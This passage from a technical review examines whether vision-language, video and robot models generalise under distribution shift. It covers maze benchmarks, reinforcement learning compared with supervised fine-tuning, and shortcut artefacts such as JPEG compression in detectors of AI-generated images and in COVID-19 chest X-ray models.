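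More surprisingly, the model improved on several visual mathematics benchmarks, although its training had included no equations or diagrams. Its average gain on three of them was larger than that of a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Its results on general visual questions stayed about the same.

Two other projects also found transfer. *Game-RL* (2025) trained four vision-language models on questions about a range of games. Accuracy on unfamiliar games rose by only 1.2 to 3.8 points, but the models also improved on general tests of visual reasoning. *Odysseus* (2026) trained a model to play five levels of *Super Mario Land*. The model also improved on five other levels and on a different game, *Super Mario Bros.*, while its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. The two Mario games share much of their play, so transfer between them is a less demanding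 test than transfer from Snake to mathematics.

### Skill or answer format

Xie and colleagues suggest that the games teach reusable skills, such as spatial understanding and planning. But the training also changed how the model answers, by rewarding it for putting its reasoning and answer in a set format and using prompts that encouraged longer reasoning. A model that reasons longer and always states a clear answer could do better on mathematics without having learned any such skills from Snake.

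Some of the evidence suggests that the model learned a skill rather than just a better answer format. Training on Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, and training on Rotation helped more with angles and lengths, whereas a better answer format should have helped equally with both. However, the training prompts contained advice written by GPT-4o, which could explain this difference. The advice for Snake included calculating the distance to each apple from its coordinates, and the advice for Rotation included finding an object's axes of symmetry. The lack of improvement on general visual questions is also evidence against a format effect, but only weak evidence, because many such questions need little reasoning.

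The most direct test is to train a control model on the format without teaching it the skill, as suggested for synthetic images. For Snake, the control would use the same boards, prompts, advice and format reward, but the moves marked as correct would be random. Xie and colleagues mention other research questioning whether reinforcement learning needs correct answers at all, so a gain in the control model would not be surprising.

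Another control would test whether the skill is visual. In Snake, the model receives the positions of the snakes and the apple as text as well as in a picture, so it could learn to play without using the picture. The evaluator can train one model on the text alone and another on the pictures alone. If the text-only model improves just as much on visual mathematics, the game probably taught the model to reason about coordinates rather than to use images better.

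## Do different shifts give the same verdict on the same model?

Different shifts do not reliably give the same verdict on the same model. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned a video generator on several types of maze for their benchmark, VR-Bench, and tested it on harder mazes, new textures and other maze types. With 3D mazes, the model kept most of its accuracy in new textures, but a version trained only on easy mazes solved almost no harder ones. With curved mazes, the pattern reversed. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could have judged either model robust or fragile, depending on which test it was.

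### How VR-Bench scores a route

VR-Bench contains 7,920 videos of solved puzzles, all generated by a program that also finds the shortest route. There are five types:

- regular mazes, on a square grid with walls
- irregular mazes, with curved paths
- 3D mazes, made of stacked cubes joined by ladders
- trapfields, which are open floors with marked tiles to avoid
- Sokoban, in which a ball has to push a box to the goal

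Wan and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the five-billion-weight version of Wan 2.2, with a separate model for each type and a single texture in training. The model receives a picture of the maze and generates a video of the ball moving to the goal. An object tracker then follows the ball so that a program can compare its route with the shortest one. Suppose that route has n steps and the model gets m of them right before its first mistake. The four main scores are:

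- **Exact match:** 1 if m = n, and 0 otherwise.
- **Precision rate:** m/n, so a first mistake at the fourth of ten steps gives 30%.
- **Success rate:** the share of videos in which the ball ends in the goal region.
- **Step deviation:** the length of the ball's route divided by the shortest length, minus one.

Wan and colleagues also use a vision-language model to check whether each video obeys the rules, for instance by keeping the ball out of the walls. They report the results only for the ordinary test, not for any of the shifts.

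### Harder mazes and new textures

For the difficulty test, the researchers trained only on easy mazes, which are smaller and simpler. The table shows exact match.

| Maze type | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Irregular | 83.3% | 66.7% | 54.2% |
| 3D | 41.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| Trapfield | 62.5% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the other two tests, training used all three difficulties. The last column gives the model's best exact-match score on any of the four types it was not trained on.

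| Training type | Training texture | New texture 1 | New texture 2 | Best on another type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3% | 1.4% | 23.6% | 5.6% |
| Irregular | 56.9% | 22.2% | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| 3D | 65.3% | 43.1% | 50.0% | 5.6% |
| Trapfield | 38.9% | 9.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sokoban | 4.2% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Wan and colleagues conclude that the model generalises strongly in all three tests. They compare it with Wan 2.2 before fine-tuning, which scored zero on exact match in every test. The comparison therefore shows that fine-tuning helped, but not how much of the skill the model retained under the shift.

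The results are more mixed when measured by retention, the share of its in-distribution score that a model keeps under a shift. On irregular mazes, the model kept 65% of its exact-match score when it went from easy to hard mazes, but only 39% and 27% in the two new textures. On 3D mazes, it kept 10% on hard mazes but 66% and 77% in the new textures. The model trained on easy regular mazes solved no easy mazes, so its retention can't be calculated. For Sokoban, the in-distribution score is too low for retention to mean much.

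Difficulty alone doesn't explain the failure on harder 3D mazes. The percentages imply 24 test mazes at each of the three difficulties. The model trained on all difficulties solved 47 of the 72, so it must have solved at least 23 of the 48 harder ones, even if it solved every easy maze. The model trained on easy mazes solved one of those 48, though it probably had fewer training examples, which may explain part of the gap.

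The small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. On regular mazes, the model solved 24 of 72 in the training texture (95% interval 22.7% to 45.4%), one in the first new texture (0.0% to 7.5%) and 17 in the second (14.4% to 35.1%). The first new texture therefore caused a real drop, while the second may have had no effect.

Some of the published figures also conflict. In the texture results, the success rates before fine-tuning for 3D mazes, Sokoban and trapfields seem to be one row out of place compared with the main results, which makes the gain on 3D mazes 100 points instead of 68.1. The scores after fine-tuning agree with the main results. But on irregular mazes in the first new texture, exact match is 22.2% and the success rate is 15.3%. The success rate should be at least as high as exact match, because any ball that follows the whole correct route should end at the goal. The two scores may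 allow different margins of error.

### Reaching the goal without solving the maze

Models trained on one type of maze hardly ever produced correct routes on another. Across the 20 pairs of a training type and a different test type, they solved about 11 of 1,440 mazes, and exact match was zero in 15 pairs. Wan and colleagues nevertheless describe transferable reasoning, mainly because success rates often rose. But in four pairs, the success rate fell below the untrained model's.

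The two scores can diverge widely. The trapfield model reached the goal in 93.1% of regular mazes, compared with 76.4% for the model trained on them, but its exact match was zero. On average, it followed the correct route for only 11% of the steps.

The success rate depends only on where the ball ends up. Wan and colleagues saw balls pass through walls or vanish and reappear, and mazes change shape during the video. On average, the trapfield model's successful routes were 57.5% longer than the shortest route, so it can't always have cut straight across the walls. Some of its routes may have been valid detours. An evaluator could find out by adding a score that accepts a continuous path of any length to the goal, as long as it crosses no wall.

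### Reinforcement learning on the same mazes

These models learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example solutions. *Wan-R1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained them further with reinforcement learning. Because both projects call their model Wan-R1, the original is called the "supervised model" here and the later one the "reinforcement model".

For each maze, the reinforcement model generates eight videos, and a program gives each a reward:

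R = 0.3 × exact match + 0.5 × precision rate + 0.2 × maze fidelity

Maze fidelity measures how little the maze changes during the video. Training then uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which makes a video more likely if its reward is above the average for that maze and less likely if it is below.

The next table compares exact match for the two models. The columns for hard mazes again come from versions trained only on easy ones.

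| Maze type | Ordinary test, supervised | Ordinary test, reinforcement | Hard, supervised | Hard, reinforcement | New textures, supervised | New textures, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3% | 61.1% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 1.4%, 23.6% | 31.9% |
| Irregular | 56.9% | 47.9% | 54.2% | 20.8% | 22.2%, 15.3% | 12.3% |
| 3D | 65.3% | 94.4% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 43.1%, 50.0% | 79.2% |
| Trapfield | 38.9% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 75.9% | 9.7%, 0.0% | 0.0% |
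| Sokoban | 4.2% | 30.6% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 0.0%, 1.4% | 0.0% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved the results on hard 3D mazes and trapfields, but it made the model worse on irregular mazes in all three tests. The paper nevertheless says that reinforcement learning consistently outperforms the supervised model. Its text gives the reinforcement model's precision rate on hard irregular mazes as 68.4%, but its table shows that the supervised model scored 68.4% and the reinforcement model 51.6%.

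Trapfields show the largest difference in results between shifts. After training on easy trapfields, the reinforcement learning model kept 96% of its exact-match score on hard ones. When the textures changed, the version trained on all difficulties fell from 90.3% to zero on exact match, and its success rate fell from 100% to 1.4%. The harder trapfields marked traps the same way as the easy ones, so the model may have learned to plan routes around one particular kind of tile.

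The evaluation could also have caused such a collapse. When the tracker loses the ball, the program reuses the last known position, so a correct video can look as if the ball stopped early. Running the tracker on the correct solution videos in each new texture would detect this. Another possible cause is a prompt that doesn't match the picture. Wan and colleagues print one video prompt for each maze type, and the trapfield prompt mentions a blue ball, a grey path and red traps. If the evaluator changed the colours but not the prompt, it would describe the maze incorrectly.

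Another reason to check the reinforcement model's texture scores is that they are identical for the two new textures on all four measures and all five maze types, which is very unlikely for two separate tests. The table above therefore counts the two sets of scores as one.

Reinforcement learning did little to improve transfer between maze types. Exact match on the other types tested was at most 6.9% after training on 3D mazes and at most 2.8% after training on Sokoban. A model trained on trapfields rose from 38.9% to 90.3% on trapfields, and the paper's summary of contributions presents this as a gain of up to 51.4 points on out-of-distribution maze types, even though the model was trained on that type.

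The comparison also favours the reinforcement model because that model had all the supervised model's training plus more, and its reward included two of the scores used in the test. Continuing supervised training for a similar time would show how much of the gain comes from extra training alone.

The choice of reward also mattered. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues used a vision-language model as the judge instead of the tracker, exact match on regular mazes fell from 33.3% at the start of training to 11.1%. The vision-language model had given a full score to a video with visible glitches. Reinforcement learning with the tracker-based reward solved no mazes when there was no supervised training first.

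### Changes of rule

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) popularised the claim that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks. In the first, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model follows instructions to navigate city streets. It answered with compass directions in training and with turns such as "left" in the test.

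| Test with the new rule | Before the comparison | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, shown as a picture | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Streets, with pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Streets, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The card scores count solved hands, and the street scores count correct individual steps. Supervised training clearly lowered scores, most of all in the street task. Reinforcement learning raised them, but only by about three points in the card task, where the model still failed on most hands.

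These tests mostly measure whether the model follows a new instruction. The same picture of a king stands for one number in training and another in the test, and only the prompt specifies which. Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rule. They trained models on black suits and tested them on red ones, and trained models on routes in New York and tested them in other cities. They report that models trained with reinforcement learning generalised there too, while those trained with supervision did poorly.

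### New images, new questions and new viewpoints

*Reason-RFT* (Tan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared four training methods on three tasks, using two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen2-VL. Two were supervised, one with answers alone and one with worked reasoning. The third used only reinforcement learning. The fourth, also called Reason-RFT, began with some worked reasoning and continued with reinforcement learning.

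Each task had its own shift. For counting, the models were trained on scenes of simple blocks and tested on a different dataset, Super-CLEVR. For geometry, the test problems came from another dataset. For the third task, the models listed what had changed between two pictures of a scene, first from a central viewpoint and then from the left and right. The table shows accuracy after each shift, with the two side views averaged.

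| Training | Counting, 2B | Counting, 7B | Geometry, 2B | Geometry, 7B | Viewpoint, 2B | Viewpoint, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 42.1% | 20.6% | 43.9% | 4.6% | 12.8% |
| Answers only | 39.2% | 33.9% | 22.5% | 25.4% | 49.8% | 54.6% |
| Worked reasoning | 46.5% | 42.4% | 25.3% | 33.0% | 43.0% | 47.9% |
| Reinforcement only | 44.8% | 53.0% | 32.5% | 54.8% | 33.7% | 56.7% |
| Reason-RFT | 51.2% | 51.0% | 33.1% | 49.3% | 64.1% | 59.0% |

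Training on answers raised the larger model's accuracy on the original geometry problems from 43.3% to 51.3% but lowered its accuracy on the new ones by 18.5 points. On the viewpoint test, the same kind of training added almost 42 points. Tan and colleagues say the methods based on reinforcement learning beat the supervised ones on the new viewpoints at both model sizes, but at the smaller size, reinforcement learning alone scored 16 points lower than training on answers.

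On the counting test, the larger model did better with reinforcement learning alone when only the images were new, but better with worked reasoning when the kind of question was new too. Three-quarters of the questions were of a kind the models had seen in training, and the rest mixed addition and subtraction, which the training questions did not. On the familiar kind, the larger model scored 63.6% with reinforcement learning alone and 45.3% with worked reasoning. On the mixed kind, it scored 21.2% and 33.6%, respectively. The combined scores of 53.0% and 42.4% mostly reflect the familiar questions, so they don't show this reversal.

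Small changes to the reward also affected generalisation. In the viewpoint task, giving partial credit raised the smaller Reason-RFT model's accuracy on the original view from 74.6% to 79.2%, but lowered it on the left view from 64.1% to 56.4%. That drop is about as large as some of the differences between training methods.

### A robot arm

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of several shifts more fully in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* They fine-tuned OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, to put objects on a plate in a simulator. The supervised version learned from 16,000 demonstrations generated by a motion-planning program. The reinforcement-learning version practised the task and received a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it.

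The vision tests used new tables or laid moving textures over the image. The semantic tests introduced new objects, receptacles and wordings. In the execution tests, the object or the robot started somewhere new, or the object moved during the attempt. The results table averages the success rates within each group.

| Tests | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised retention | Reinforcement retention |
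|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| Vision (5 tests) | 64.2% | 76.6% | 82% | 82% |
| Semantics (7 tests) | 54.0% | 72.8% | 69% | 78% |
| Execution (3 tests) | 39.8% | 78.3% | 51% | 83% |

Reinforcement learning gave higher success rates than supervised training in every group, but it did not retain a larger share of its performance under visual changes. Its advantage in retention was mostly under execution changes. When the robot's arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the model trained with supervision succeeded in 33.9% of attempts and the one trained with reinforcement learning in 79.7%.

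The researchers suggest that the difference comes from the range of movements in each version's training. Both trained with the same 16 tables, so neither had more visual variety. But through trial and error, the reinforcement version had moved through a wider range of positions and gripper angles, and had practised recovering from failed grasps. The planner's demonstrations followed a narrow set of paths and probably contained no failed grasps.

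A reproduction in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov, 2026) supports this pattern, but also shows that the original supervised baseline was weaker than it needed to be. A supervised version trained on only 2,000 demonstrations and stopped early beat the published one. It almost matched reinforcement learning on vision, at 74% against 76%, but was still far behind on execution, at 46% against 82%. Continuing from this version with reinforcement learning, for half as many steps, gave 78% on vision but only 51% on execution. Some of these configurations had just one training run, so small differences may be noise, but the gap in execution is too large to dismiss as noise.

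### Credit for the data and the prompts

If reinforcement learning helps by changing what a model trains on, better data might give supervised training the same benefit. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, argue that this is largely what happens. In GRPO, a model answers each training question several times, and the update for an answer with reward rᵢ depends on

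Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every rᵢ equals the mean and Aᵢ is zero. The model then learns almost nothing from that question, so GRPO in effect skips the easiest and hardest examples. Supervised training uses them all.

To test the idea, Lu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B name the object in each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs eight times. They called a photograph easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. They then ran supervised training on equal numbers of each.

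| Training photographs | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| Easy | 79.2% | 59.4% | 42.2% |
| Medium | 85.5% | 58.7% | 42.5% |
| Hard | 85.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% |

Training on medium or hard photographs raised in-distribution accuracy on ImageNet equally, but training on hard ones lowered accuracy on the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R by 14 points. Lu and colleagues report that supervised training without the hard examples generalised better than reinforcement learning on the full set. Hard photographs may include wrong or ambiguous labels, in which case label quality would partly explain the result.

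The effect was much smaller when the task was to draw a box around an object described in words. Training the same model on hard examples changed accuracy on that task's two shifted tests by +0.4 and −1.0 points, so filtering by difficulty probably doesn't explain every advantage of reinforcement learning. It also doesn't obviously explain the robot results, where the supervised version lacked examples of unusual positions and recoveries.

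*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of the poor generalisation of supervised fine-tuning to unvaried prompts. If every training example states the same rule in the same words, a model can learn the answers without using the rule, and will then fail when the rule changes. Varying the instructions during supervised training helped models generalise well to new instructions. Adding worked reasoning helped with harder problems, such as larger Sokoban grids with more boxes and card puzzles with five cards. With both changes, supervised training matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's tests.

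This is a good explanation for why supervised training failed in Chu and colleagues' card game, where all the training hands used one rule. But reinforcement learning on the same rule did not fail in this way, so a fixed prompt seems to do more harm under supervised training. The explanation is less likely for failures where the instruction stays the same and only the image changes.

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), which concerns language models, adds that many comparisons use weak or early models or data of uneven quality. Many also measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it gains new ones that generalise. To compare the two training methods fairly, an evaluator should give both the same mazes and variety of prompts. A second supervised run without the hardest mazes would directly test Lu and colleagues' explanation. The evaluator should report results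 for harder mazes, new textures and new maze types separately, because the better method may differ between them.

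## How can an artefact pass for the cue a model was meant to learn?

An artefact can pass for the target cue if it correlates with the correct answer in both the training and test images. An evaluator may then credit the model with a skill it lacks, or blame the wrong change when its score falls, as the faint trail in the earlier maze pictures showed. Some of the best-documented examples come from detecting AI-generated images and diagnosing COVID-19 from chest X-rays.

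### Specks in the mazes

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to say whether a maze can be solved. Half the training mazes have a route to the goal. A program saves 95% of the solvable mazes as JPEG files, which discard fine detail to save space, and 95% of the unsolvable ones as PNG files, which keep every pixel exactly. JPEG compression leaves faint specks beside sharp black lines, and the specks remain when the model receives the picture as pixels. The presence or absence of specks therefore matches the label for 95% of the training mazes.

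One model ignores the walls and answers "solvable" whenever it finds specks. Its accuracy is q, the share of test images in which the specks agree with the correct answer. Another model traces the walls and gets 80% right on every test. A mixed model uses the specks on a random half of the images and the walls on the rest, so its accuracy is the average of the other two models' accuracies.

| Test | q | Specks only | Walls only | Mixed |
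|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mazes from the same program | 95% | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Larger mazes from the same program | 95% | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Mazes redrawn as hedges, all saved as PNG | 50% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Mazes from a program that swaps the two formats | 5% | 5% | 80% | 42.5% |

A developer who chose by in-distribution accuracy would pick the model that uses only specks and reject the one that uses only walls.

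The larger mazes then give a false pass, because the model keeps all of its accuracy without using the walls. Testing on ten thousand more large mazes would narrow the confidence interval around 95%, but it wouldn't provide better evidence that the model can trace routes.

No picture in the hedge test has specks, so the model answers "unsolvable" every time and is right for half the mazes. The evaluator concludes that the model can't cope with hedges, but it would also have scored 50% on mazes with the original black walls if the program had saved all those pictures as PNG files. Adding hedge mazes to the training set may not fix the problem. If the program saves them in the old way, accuracy on new hedge mazes from that program will rise to 95%, but the model will still be ignoring the walls.

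Real models are more likely to resemble the mixed model, whose results are harder to interpret. Its score falls from 87.5% to 65%, which looks like an ordinary partial failure to generalise, although its use of the walls hasn't changed.

A score far below chance is more informative than one at chance. A model that couldn't read hedges would get about half the answers right. A score of 5% means the model must be using something that reliably predicts the answer, but in the wrong direction.

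### File format and image size in GenImage

A detector of AI-generated images is meant to tell them from photographs by any trace that the generating process leaves. GenImage, a large benchmark, combines ImageNet's photographs with about as many pictures from eight generators. Seven are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise. The other, BigGAN, is a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type. Researchers usually train a detector on one generator's pictures and test it on the others'. Detectors tend to be almost perfect on the generator they were trained on and poor on the rest, which looks like a failure to transfer to a new source.

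In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the two classes also differed in ways unrelated to generation. The photographs were JPEGs of many sizes, mostly saved at a quality of 96 out of 100. The generated pictures were PNGs, and each generator had one fixed size, from 128×128 pixels for BigGAN to 1024×1024 for Midjourney. They found a similar difference in compression in five other detection datasets.

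To test whether detectors used this difference, Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated test images. Accuracy dropped steeply even at a quality of 95, because the detectors now classified most generated images as photographs. But compression can also destroy the traces left by the generator, which could explain the drop. They therefore compressed real photographs of faces that came as PNG files, which contain no such traces. Compression alone made a detector trained on Midjourney pictures more likely to classify these photographs as real, raising its accuracy from 80.4% without compression to 94.8% at a quality of 95 and 100% at a quality of 60.

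The 80.4% also shows that this detector used more than the file format, because a detector that relied only on compression would have labelled every uncompressed photograph as generated. However, the face photographs came from Flickr, so some may have kept traces of compression from before they became PNG files.

Detectors could also use image size to tell photographs from generated pictures. They resized every picture to 224×224 pixels. A typical photograph, about 450 pixels across, shrinks more than a 256-pixel generated picture, so resizing leaves different traces in each. After removing the difference in compression, Grommelt and colleagues tested the detectors on photographs of many sizes. Detectors did worse on photographs close in size to the generated pictures they had trained on. For example, the one trained on BigGAN classified most photographs correctly, except those with a side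 of 100 to 150 pixels.

### Training without the two biases

Grommelt and colleagues next retrained the detectors on data in which compression no longer predicted the label. They kept only photographs saved at quality 96 and saved the generated pictures at the same quality. When they compressed the test images to quality 95, the retrained detectors had an average accuracy of 67.2% across generators, compared with 53.9% for the original detectors.

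Without the extra compression of the test images, however, transfer between generators hardly improved. The researchers had expected it to get worse, because every generator's set had the same JPEG difference, which should have helped detectors transfer between sets. They suggest that diffusion models trained on JPEG photographs learn to imitate compression traces. A detector might then learn to tell real traces from one generator's imitations, which would be less useful for detecting another generator's imitations.

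The larger gain came from matching size as well. This was practical only for the three generators with 512×512 pictures, because most of the photographs are close to that size. Grommelt and colleagues selected photographs with sides of 450 to 550 pixels, took an equal number of generated pictures for each ImageNet class, and cropped all the images to 450 pixels before shrinking them. They tested on photographs and generated pictures of all sizes. Average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for ResNet-50 and from 74.1% to 85.8% for Swin-T, a small transformer. The new procedure also resized and cropped the test images differently, so the gain may not come entirely from the training data. The detectors achieved it despite training on about 75,000 images instead of 320,000.

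GenImage produced both of the errors in the maze example. Stable Diffusion and Wukong make pictures of the same size, and detectors trained on Stable Diffusion had seemed to transfer very well to Wukong. Matching the sizes lowered that accuracy by about 7 points, so part of the success was a false pass. For another pair of generators, accuracy rose by 41.3 points, so the biased training data had caused much of the earlier failure, which had looked like the difficulty of an unfamiliar generator.

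The choice of real photographs can change the result as much as the choice of generator. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2024) compared detectors using AUC, here the chance that a generated picture gets a higher "generated" score than a photograph. DIRE, which measures how closely a diffusion model can reproduce a picture, had an average AUC of 0.997 when the photographs were JPEG files from COCO, but 0.455 when they were uncompressed files from the RAISE collection. For pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 alone, the two figures were 0.999 and 0.376. The paper's own detector, which learns only from real photographs, changed much less, from 0.922 to 0.893.

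Compression can't fully explain DIRE's results, because DIRE also scored only 0.534 with LSUN, a collection that Cozzolino and colleagues list as compressed. The collections also differ in content and image size.

More recent detectors may have the same weakness. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested several on GenImage after saving the generated pictures as JPEG files at a quality of 96. Two of them, NPR and SAFE, scored 51.5% and 50.3%, about the same as guessing. Both rely on fine patterns between neighbouring pixels. Compression could have removed a shortcut or damaged legitimate patterns they use, and the scores alone don't show which.

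### Compression that seemed to help

An artefact can distort a test even if the detector has never trained on it. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, studied detectors that calculate a score from an existing model without training on real and generated examples. One passes each picture through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it. Generated pictures tend to change less than photographs do. A second network, AlexNet in one version of the method, measures the change.

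Zhou and Wang used 800 photographs and 700 generated pictures from GenImage. The table shows the AUC of the AlexNet version as they compressed the test images more heavily. For the second row, they first saved every picture as a JPEG at quality 95, so that both classes had the same final format.

| Test images | No further compression | Quality 70 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original formats | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
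| All saved as JPEG first | 0.749 | 0.753 | 0.760 |

When the images kept their original formats, discarding detail appeared to make generated images easier to detect. Zhou and Wang explain that the photographs had already been JPEG-compressed, so compressing them again changed them less than it changed the generated images. Giving all the images the same format halved the rise in AUC, from 0.022 to 0.011. They traced almost all of the remaining rise to BigGAN, whose AUC went from 0.879 to 0.979.

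These differences are small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. The apparent benefit also depended on how the method prepared the images. When Zhou and Wang left the images at their own resolution instead of resizing them to 512 pixels, compression lowered the AUC from 0.735 to 0.693. An evaluator who saw only the original rise could have reported that the detector was robust to compression. When the images were not compressed further, saving them all in one format changed the score by only 0.009, so the bias affected the claim about robustness more than the claim about accuracy.

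### Faces that the file header gives away

In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe a fall in their own results that may have been attributed to the wrong cause. They had combined several existing detectors into one system and tested it on 2,000 pictures of faces, half of them photographs and half generated by StyleGAN, a GAN released in 2019. Every picture was a 1024×1024 JPEG, so neither size nor file type distinguished the classes.

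The photographs were more heavily compressed than the generated faces. The header of a JPEG file contains a table of numbers that sets how coarsely the format rounds off detail, and larger numbers mean heavier compression. Singh and colleagues checked 250 files from each class and found that all the photographs shared one table, whose numbers added up to 1,483, and all the generated faces shared another, whose numbers added up to 375. A program could therefore sort these files perfectly without reading any pixels. The researchers made this check only after a reviewer asked about compression.

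The best individual detector had an AUC of 0.996 on the faces, but only 0.456 (95% interval 0.331 to 0.586) on a second collection of 80 screenshots. Singh and colleagues say that two explanations fit this fall equally well. A detector trained on GAN pictures may not transfer to new subjects and newer generators, or it may have relied on a difference in compression between the two classes. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses both classes in the same way, which would remove any such difference. To separate the two explanations, they would have to save all the faces with the same compression and test again, which they haven't done.

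The detector hadn't trained on these faces, so their compression could have helped it only if it had already learned to associate compression with real photographs. This is plausible because Grommelt and colleagues found that association in all six datasets they examined, and the photographs in the face collection are also the more heavily compressed class.

### A detector that ranked images backwards

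Unstable cues can also come from sources other than file formats. In *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026) built SynthCLIC, a dataset that pairs each photograph with generated pictures of similar content. A vision-language model described each photograph, and four recent generators made pictures from the description. The researchers then trained a single layer on CLIP's frozen features to separate photographs from generated pictures.

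The detector had an AUC of 0.921 on new images from SynthCLIC and 0.094 on CNNSpot, an older benchmark made up mostly of GAN pictures. In about nine out of ten random pairs of a photograph and a generated image from CNNSpot, it gave the photograph the higher "generated" score. Reversing its scores would have given an AUC of 0.906, so the features still separated the two classes well, but the rule learned on SynthCLIC ranked them in the wrong order.

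Willi and colleagues compared the detector's scores with 168 descriptions of photographic qualities to find out what the rule might be. Among images of the same class, those with clean framing, high clarity and clean rendering in low light tended to get higher "generated" scores. Those with the texture of instant film, a documentary look or legible text tended to get lower ones. Each correlation was modest (for example, 0.33 for clean framing).

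The reversal makes sense if the detector treats a polished look as a sign of generation. Recent generators often produce pictures that look more polished than ordinary photographs, while many older GAN pictures have low resolution and visible flaws. Polish would then accompany "generated" in SynthCLIC and "real" in CNNSpot, much like the swapped formats in the maze example. The detector's scores also had a fairly similar pattern of correlations on both datasets, which suggests that it applied much the same rule to each. But correlations can't show that the detector uses polish, and Willi and colleagues don't claim to have found one artefact responsible for the reversal. They conclude that the two datasets led to different decision rules.

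Polish is less clearly an artefact than file format is, because it comes partly from the generator itself. A developer who only needs to detect today's generators might accept it as evidence that an image is generated. Relying on polish becomes a problem when the developer claims that the detector has learned what generated images have in common.

A reversed ranking doesn't prove that a dataset is biased either. Zhou and Wang tested another training-free method, which assumes that adding noise changes a photograph's features less than a generated picture's. At one noise level, the method had an AUC of 0.408 for pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. When every image had the same format, the AUC was still only 0.400. The features of the Stable Diffusion pictures did change less than those of the photographs, so the method's assumption was wrong for that generator.

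### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported models that could detect the disease accurately on chest X-rays. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) found that such models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The models appeared accurate on images like those used in training but failed on images from new hospitals.

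DeGrave and colleagues write that researchers had gathered the training data in a way nearly ideal for learning shortcuts. If the COVID-19 scans come from one set of hospitals and the rest from another, a model can tell them apart by, for example, the style of the letter that marks the patient's left side, much as the earlier pneumonia network used a metal token. Adding more scans from the same hospitals wouldn't help, because the new scans would carry the same markers.

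Differences between patients can have the same effect. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* describes two cases from early in the pandemic. Some models trained on children's X-rays and then given adults' X-rays predicted whether the patient was a child. Another model, trained on images of patients who were either standing or lying down, learned to recognise the position because patients lying down were more likely to be ill. *RoentMod* lists medical devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, among the known shortcuts in chest X-rays.

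These shortcuts differ in how well they carry over to other hospitals. A marker used by one hospital may be absent from the next, so a test there would expose the model's weakness, even if the evaluator wrongly attributed it to different scanners or patients. But very ill patients are likely to be lying down at other hospitals too, so a model that relies on the patient's position could do well there without detecting any sign of COVID-19 in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that testing on external data isn't enough to show that a model relies on medically relevant evidence.

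This uncertainty remains in a more recent project, *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, despite an apparently good external result. The project tested a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia on X-rays from a separate institution. When the model diagnosed viral pneumonia there, it was right 85.6% of the time, although the test included only 59 cases of it. According to the paper, the researchers did not check whether the model relied on markers, image borders or areas outside the lungs. The external score is useful evidence that the model can work at that institution, but some of the correct diagnoses could have come from such artefacts.

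*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the datasets themselves, using models called detectives that each check for one possible shortcut. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 scans from the others, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, any model trained on the data could use that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast between the two classes in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists. They found neither difference in three collections that medical professionals had curated, two of which also combined scans from several institutions. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts, such as patient position.

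### What matched training images leave in place

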